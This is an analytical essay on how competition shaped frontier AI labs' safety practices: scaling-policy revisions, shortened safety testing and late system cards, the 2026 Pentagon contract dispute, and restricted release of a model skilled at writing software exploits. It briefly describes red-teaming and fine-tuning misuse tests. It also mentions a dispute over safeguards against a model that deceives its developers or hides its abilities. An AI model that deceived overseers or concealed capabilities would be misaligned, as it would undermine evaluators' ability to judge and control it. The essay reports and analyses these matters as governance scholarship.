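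His point about influence is harder to judge. If rivals copy Anthropic only while it is at the frontier, then it would lose its influence if it paused and fell behind. But rivals can copy a loosened promise as easily as a strict one. A lab that wanted to drop its own limit on development could now point out that the company best known for caution had already done so.

### Where the policies stand

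Anthropic has revised its policy several times since the rewrite, mostly in small ways. In April 2026 it made explicit that it remains free to pause even when its commitments don't require it to. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, limited access to the unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees, partly because the company had grown so much. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read them; the rest now see a version with minimal redactions. This slightly weakens a check on the company, since employees who have read the full report are best placed to object if the public version is misleading.

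OpenAI kept its own limit on development after Anthropic's rewrite. Its April 2025 framework still required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still using the 2025 thresholds when it announced in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

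By then a revision was under way. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, citing the Hugging Face break-in, early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not mention Anthropic's policy as a reason. At the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November it described its use of safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

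Google DeepMind published a third version of its framework in September 2025. The new version added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some models used only internally. xAI replaced its draft with a final policy in August 2025, some months after its own deadline.

These policies are no longer entirely voluntary. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and give reasons for any significant change within 30 days. Anthropic responded with a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin criticised for having "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". OpenAI (2026) published an equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation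 for practices that go beyond the law. The law applied to both companies, so OpenAI did not need Anthropic's example to write its framework. The law also gives any lab a reason to keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document, where breaking them is less likely to lead to a penalty.

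## Shorter safety tests and late safety reports, 2024 to 2025

A written safety policy helps only if the lab takes the time to run the tests it describes. In 2024 and 2025, employees, outside testers and journalists described several times when OpenAI or Google rushed its safety tests or released a model before publishing its system card. Many of them blamed competition.

### What the tests involve

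In the quickest tests, an automated program puts thousands of questions to a model and marks the answers, which takes hours or days. Red-teaming, in which people try to trick the model into giving dangerous answers, takes longer because specialists have to judge, for example, whether instructions for making a toxin would work. To test a model on long tasks, testers also have to connect it to software tools, and if they do this badly, a capable model can look harmless.

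Fine-tuning tests take even longer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. Testers use it to see how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it to do harm. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, these tests need custom datasets, extra training and outside experts. If testers find a problem in any test, the lab should fix it and test again.

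Extra time matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 conversations, and specialists can hold 100 conversations a day. They have a 39 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once in five days, and a 95 per cent chance in 30 days. A program that ran 10,000 conversations overnight would almost certainly trigger a dangerous answer, but that helps only if the program can recognise it. Testers of GPT-4 discovered some of its worrying abilities only after two months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025).

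### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations and respond to images, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had published five months earlier. Three people familiar with the launch told The Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal carried, that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that some safety staff felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the tests took one week.

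*Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gives a similar figure of nine days, with staff working more than 20 hours a day. One source said safety teams pleaded for more time with Murati, then the chief technology officer. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but told them this date could not move.

The sources said that the date depended largely on Google, which was due to open its annual developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from the conference and prevent any impression that Google was pulling ahead. As with ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI was trying to launch before a rival released its own product.

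OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. But a member of its preparedness team told the Post that he had spoken to the company's leaders in April, when he realised that time would be short, and they had agreed on a fallback. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. This safeguard let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed, but it also suggests that the newest version's readiness did not decide the date. The team member said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed" and his team did not want to repeat it.

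People disagree about whether the haste led OpenAI to miss a danger. According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion instead of "medium". Under OpenAI's rules, a high rating should have kept the model off the market. OpenAI replied that the later tests used a flawed method. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion as a danger before releases.

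The launch of o1 in September 2024 caused a similar argument inside OpenAI, but for a different reason. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman insisted on releasing the model almost as soon as training ended, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Some staff thought the model was not consistent or safe enough. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said the release showed that OpenAI had evaluated the model rigorously. If the source is right, OpenAI was competing for investors' confidence rather than racing to beat a particular rival product.

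### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests, while some testers of o3, the successor to o1, had less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

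They also complained that OpenAI had promised fine-tuning tests for dangerous misuse but had run them only on older and weaker models. They said it tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable explanation for quicker question-and-answer tests, but a much weaker one for why OpenAI left out fine-tuning on newer models, since fine-tuning needs new data and expert judgement each time.

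METR publicly made a similar complaint about o3. It wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple connections to tools, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. The most worrying result of a short deadline is a test that understates a model's ability, because the lab may then decide the model needs fewer safeguards.

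However, the comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Stratechery, March 2025), Altman recalled that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and at first planned to launch it in January 2023. OpenAI was then preparing its first mass-market product and had no public rival to match, so six months was never its normal testing time.

The time allowed for testing did not keep shrinking. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual and deserved "a bunch of credit" for sharing sensitive information, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. Competition had not eased since April, so OpenAI evidently had some choice about how much time to allow. The criticism that spring may have influenced its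 decision.

### Late and missing reports

A late system card does not prove that the tests were late, because a lab can finish testing and be slow to write up the results. It does mean that customers and rivals begin using the model before outsiders can check the lab's work. In the first months of 2025, practice varied widely, even within OpenAI:

| Model or product | Released | System card |
|---|---|---|
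| OpenAI's o3-mini | 31 January | Same day |
| OpenAI's deep research | Early February | Weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | Same day |

Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) points out that Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish a report with every major public release that went beyond the state of the art. Google had made similar promises to the G7 countries and at the Seoul summit.

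Google replied that it had tested the model before release. It called the release experimental, and Tulsee Doshi, who led the product, said Google would publish a model card when the model became generally available, according to *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. Google had not followed that rule with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available but had no card.

Google published six pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the release, while the model was still a preview. This was earlier than the schedule Doshi had described, probably partly because of criticism. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised one detailed technical report per model family, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities.

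Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. He thought Google might not have finished its tests, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until full release. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

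A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of a breach of trust, partly because it had not confirmed whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. Google then said that the institute had tested it (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would get no separate system card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many tests, but the company was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a medium rating for persuasion. Kahn and Nolan observe that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the improved model had crossed a threshold. A lab that always has a stronger model on sale could use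 the same argument to release most of its models without safety reports.

Meta did publish a card for Llama 4 that April, but safety researchers criticised it for being as brief as Google's. Three companies had disappointed the same critics within a few weeks. No one has produced a document or a witness to show that any of them was copying another, though the timing might suggest that each felt freer to publish a late or brief report once another had. The companies gave different reasons, and OpenAI had already been late with its report on deep research before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

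### DeepSeek's R1 as a test of cause

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost much less to use, and within a week DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January Altman called R1 impressive and said it was invigorating to have a new competitor. He added that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward, as The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reports.

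Few executives have said so plainly that a rival was changing their release schedule. Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, and Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) linked the two events in its headline. The earlier announcements point the other way:

- On 20 December 2024 Altman said that OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards, according to Quartz.
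- On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini and said that OpenAI had finished a version to release in about two weeks, as Windows Central's *OpenAI will launch o3 mini in a couple of weeks* (2025) records.
- OpenAI released o3-mini exactly two weeks later, with its system card.

So R1 did not make OpenAI release o3-mini earlier, and the outside tests were already over, so R1 can't have shortened them. The full o3 came out in mid-April, much later than planned. Its testers were the ones who complained of having only days, so OpenAI must have used the extra months for something other than giving them more time.

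OpenAI is more likely to have hurried the release of deep research. It came out less than a week after Altman's post, and its system card was weeks late. OpenAI must have built most of it before R1 existed, but could have brought the launch forward by days or weeks. Only an internal schedule from before 20 January would show whether it did.

R1 had a clearer effect on what OpenAI gave away. In the March interview, Altman said DeepSeek had succeeded because it offered a frontier model for free and showed users the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI had kept its models' chain of thought hidden, for what he called good reasons. He called R1 "a good wake-up call" and said it had changed his mind about what free users should get. They received o3-mini at its launch, and he said they would also get GPT-5. After R1, he also told users that OpenAI would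 keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

Altman's attitude to caution may have shifted too. When asked whether there was still any point in being "precious" about releases, he accepted that OpenAI had been too conservative in the past. He said AI would spread everywhere and it hardly mattered whose model did something bad, but he would still like OpenAI to be as responsible as it could. OpenAI added its competitor clause the following month. His remarks show that he was already thinking along those lines, but they don't show that R1 was the reason.

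### How far rivals caused the cuts

GPT-4o is the only case here in which insiders named a specific rival event as the reason for a short testing period. The dates fit their account, and OpenAI's fallback plan supports it. For o3, the sources named competitors in general. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, there is no inside testimony, and the experts who blamed competition inferred this from Google's behaviour.

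General competition can shorten tests even if no rival sets a deadline. Suppose a full set of tests would delay a release by eight weeks. If the model would otherwise lead the market for a year, the lab loses 15 per cent of that time, but if rivals will overtake it within three months, the lab loses more than 60 per cent. A lab in the second case has a much stronger reason to look for quicker tests, and its managers might truthfully say they were not reacting to any particular company.

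Politics is the main alternative to rivalry as an explanation for the reporting failures, and Nolan and Kahn mention both. The Trump administration had cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and at the Paris summit in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance argued for putting growth ahead of safety. This shift would explain why several companies became careless at the same time about their promises to governments, since the government they had promised first no longer seemed to care. It explains much less about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched while Biden was still in office.

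Google also delayed a wide release despite the same competitive pressure. In May 2025, two months after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, it announced a stronger mode called Deep Think. Google's *Gemini 2.5* says that Google was "taking extra time" for more safety evaluations and expert advice before offering the mode widely. Google may also have needed that time to work on the product.

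### Publication duties and the releases of 2026

Skipping a safety report is now riskier because California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. A system card can serve as that report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

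This law would rule out only some of the excuses from 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so OpenAI could no longer exempt a model merely because it sold a better one. But the law does not count access as a release if the developer gives it mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company in Google's position could still argue that an "experimental" release falls under that exception, although the argument would be weak if the company was also promoting the model to the public.

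Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to send the regulator, the EU's AI Office, a report on the risks of their most capable models. The public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

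Such rules weaken the competitive pressure to skip safety reports, because a lab gains little by skipping a report that its rivals must also publish. They do less to prevent rushed testing. SB 53 sets no minimum testing time, so a lab can test for a week and still publish its report on time.

OpenAI's more recent releases suggest that it now reports on a wider range of products. In July 2026 it published the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) for a pair of voice models, though 15 months earlier it had declined to write a system card for GPT-4.1. Outside testers also see more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. METR's list of what OpenAI provided does not include the number of days, so the time cannot be compared with the four weeks for GPT-5. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's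 communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

Critics now argue more about whether OpenAI has followed its own framework. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute that February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Safety experts said that the rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had not added them. OpenAI answered that its framework did not require them in that case. Under SB 53, a regulator could now have to interpret the framework's wording.

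## The Pentagon contract dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal business, and OpenAI announced its own military agreement the same day. OpenAI's conduct can be read as undercutting Anthropic, because it was taking work Anthropic stood to lose, or as following Anthropic, because it announced very similar limits. The government's power to punish a supplier also gave every other lab a reason to hesitate before refusing as Anthropic had.

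### What the Pentagon asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for the public. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms for some time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

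That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every lab by ordering his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI services contracts.

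The phrase covers more than it seems to, because the law permits a good deal. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), pointed out that US agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

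Officials thought Anthropic was trying to control military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That worry is reasonable, since a commander can't stop to negotiate, and it gives the Pentagon a reason to choose another supplier, which Amodei agreed it was free to do.

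### Refusal and penalty

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

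Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of Anthropic's customers were unaffected.

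The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence in court that the full set of measures would reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. A loss of $2 billion would be at least 20 times a year's income from the agreement, so a lab that counted only the lost contract would badly underestimate what refusing could cost.

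### OpenAI's agreement

Altman announced OpenAI's deal on X on 27 February. He wrote that two of the company's most important principles were prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon agreed with both, as The Intercept (2026) reported. OpenAI published part of the contract the next day and added to it on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows a comparison with the terms Anthropic had insisted on:

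| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that Anthropic's policy allows | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
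| Automated decisions | Not one of the two disputed limits | No high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-only access, classifiers and cleared OpenAI staff |

OpenAI's limits were less strict than Anthropic's as written but easier to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical way to block a forbidden use. The military version had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic had no access to the scores. OpenAI therefore had a point when it wrote that other labs had reduced their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI's own models would run in the cloud behind classifiers that it could update, and it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

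The weapons clause is weaker than OpenAI's summary suggests, because it prohibits only what other rules already prohibit. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of a weapon, and no law required it, the clause would not require it either. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing. But in the wording OpenAI published, the only policy with a version date is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites for its testing requirements.

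OpenAI relies more on the contract's restriction to cloud deployment. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow. This restriction would seriously hinder a weapon that has to work without a connection, but it would matter less for one that could stay in contact with a data centre. In that case, the classifiers and OpenAI's staff would have to notice the misuse.

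The first version of the surveillance clause also left a gap. It covered "private information", which may not include records that anyone can buy from a data broker. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance misleading at best. The 2 March addition addressed the gap by prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans through "commercially acquired" personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

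The revised clause goes further than Anthropic's limit in one respect, since it covers deliberate surveillance of a single American as well as mass surveillance. But it covers only intentional surveillance. Anthropic had warned during the negotiations that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and the clause does not clearly prevent that.

The Intercept complained that OpenAI gave the public no proof that its limits would hold. Amodei was harsher in a message to his staff on 27 February, calling OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

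### Pressure from staff and customers

Altman told OpenAI's employees about the revision in an internal memo, which he then posted on X, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. He evidently cared what employees thought of the deal, although most chief executives would write to their staff about a contract this controversial. OpenAI said publicly that it changed the wording to make its principles as clear as possible.

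A group of OpenAI and Google employees also supported Anthropic in court, filing a brief in their personal capacities on 13 March, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Staff rarely back a competitor against the government, particularly when their own employer has just signed a contract with it. But the brief can't have caused OpenAI to revise its agreement, because the revision came 11 days earlier. The brief also doesn't show that the employees objected to OpenAI's contract. OpenAI had itself told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, so an employee could support both the brief and the contract.

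The brief is therefore better evidence of sympathy for Anthropic than of a threat to leave. It only weakly supports the claim that OpenAI must match Anthropic or lose researchers, though the memo makes it slightly more plausible that Altman had his staff in mind when he reopened the terms. That sympathy did not keep either employer out of military work, and by October the Pentagon had expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

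Several government agencies blocked Claude within hours of Trump's order, but in April news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic had not suffered much, since its valuation had risen. The judge replied that an early court order had suspended the penalties, so the company's good year did not show what effect they would have had.

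### Undercutting or following

OpenAI accepted the general permission that Anthropic had rejected, on the same day the government punished Anthropic for refusing. If all the leading labs had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without frontier models. With only one lab refusing, the Pentagon could buy from another, as Hegseth had reminded Amodei. On this reading, OpenAI undercut Anthropic and made refusal less effective for anyone who might later try it.

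The Pentagon's later conduct fits this reading. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

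Yet Anthropic would probably have been penalized even if OpenAI had not signed. Hegseth had threatened the penalty three days earlier, and he had other suppliers. OpenAI's models did not quickly replace Claude either. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many of its systems contained the model.

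OpenAI also says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. It would have had little reason to do this if it only wanted Anthropic's business. But the request would also have helped OpenAI, because critics could hardly have accused it of accepting weak terms if Anthropic had then signed them.

The order of events is the first reason to think OpenAI followed Anthropic. Anthropic's limits had been in its military terms from the start. OpenAI secured written limits on both subjects within three days of Hegseth saying, on 24 February, that no other vendor had raised these concerns. If he was right, the timing suggests that OpenAI's limits came up because Anthropic had refused. But Hegseth was bargaining and had a motive to make Anthropic look isolated. OpenAI also says it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not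 ready, which would mean it had concerns of its own.

OpenAI can hardly have negotiated a whole contract in the hours after Trump's order. The talks must have begun earlier, so the penalty could have affected only the date and the final terms. The revision, however, could have been drafted in response to criticism, since three days is plenty of time to write two clauses.

The most telling similarity is the ban on surveillance with bought data. Amodei had publicly identified this gap in the law on 26 February. The contract language OpenAI published two days later did not mention bought data, but the 2 March version did. Amodei noted that members of Congress from both parties had also objected to the practice, so the idea was not Anthropic's alone. But OpenAI was clearly writing with Anthropic in mind. On its page about the agreement, OpenAI answers Anthropic's arguments about both limits and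 says its contract has better guarantees than Anthropic's original one.

Hegseth's January order, which made the same demand of every lab, was the main pressure they shared. It explains why OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", but not why OpenAI also obtained limits.

Tech Policy Press was puzzled that OpenAI could advertise limits that seemed identical to the ones that had sunk Anthropic's deal. This was possible partly because OpenAI tied most of its limits to existing rules, while Michael objected to terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". But the Pentagon then agreed to restrict its use of bought data, which the law allows it to use. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon could apparently accept more restrictions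 than it had admitted, at least from a company that was not publicly defying it.

OpenAI would probably have signed a classified contract in 2026 whatever Anthropic did. Its acceptance of the Pentagon's general terms looks more like undercutting Anthropic than following it. The revised surveillance clause looks more like following, because OpenAI would have been under far less pressure to close that gap, and to do it in three days, if Anthropic had not just lost its largest public customer over the same issue. OpenAI did not copy the expensive part of Anthropic's decision, which was its willingness to lose the customer.

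### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March while the case continued. She made that protection permanent on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no power to order military contractors to boycott the company.

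The government's lawyers had conceded by then that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. A lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms can therefore still lose the contract, but her ruling protects it from wider punishment.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a 2018 procurement law. It refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority concluded that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised.

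The difference comes largely from the wording of the two laws. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. The 2018 law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product, and the D.C. Circuit majority held that a supplier's motives don't matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts did disagree about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the majority thought it was reacting to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

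The majority also reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. The same is true of every lab, and especially of OpenAI, which has said that it keeps full control of its safeguards and can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using its models. OpenAI was safe from designation mainly because it had accepted the contract term.

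In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, a lab that wants to follow Anthropic's example will know the consequences in advance. Labs would then be under pressure from a customer, rather than a competitor, to be less cautious.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude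 out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Under Lin's ruling, it may not forbid those contractors to use Claude for anything else.

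## Restricted release of models with strong hacking abilities

On 7 April 2026, while its lawsuits against the Pentagon were under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to only about 50 organisations. OpenAI and Google also restricted models with strong hacking abilities that year, but they mostly restricted special versions, while their main models stayed on sale. OpenAI first limited the release of an entire new model in June, after the government asked it to.

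### What Anthropic held back

A flaw in a program becomes dangerous once somebody works out how to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangers in the company's models, said that Mythos could both find flaws and write exploits for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In tests, the model found flaws, some of them decades old, in every major operating system and web browser.

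Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes these abilities to the model's general skill with software. If that is right, rivals would develop them too just by improving their own programming models. Graham expected this to take six to 18 months, and Anthropic wanted to give maintainers of important software a head start.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was therefore among the first to use its best model. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

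By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Finding flaws had become easier than checking, reporting and fixing them, so many partners were also using Mythos to write fixes. Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws the partners had fixed. Until someone fixes a flaw, an attacker with an equally good model may find it too.

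Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It does not give the public the hacking abilities that had worried Anthropic in April, because its classifiers pass requests about hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5, which answers such requests itself.

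A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that did. Outside testers had by then spent weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards, so Anthropic must have been close to finishing them.

### What the delay cost

Amodei has said that Mythos-class models existed in February and became generally available in June, a delay of about four months. Mowshowitz lists the delay among the costly safety decisions that Amodei cited in his October reply to Nathan Calvin.

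Caution probably delayed general release by four months at most. Any new model needs some weeks of testing, and Fable 5 was a different model from the one Anthropic had in February. It cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had probably spent some of the time making the technology cheaper to run. Graham also told Axios that the company had never formally planned to offer the preview version to everyone.

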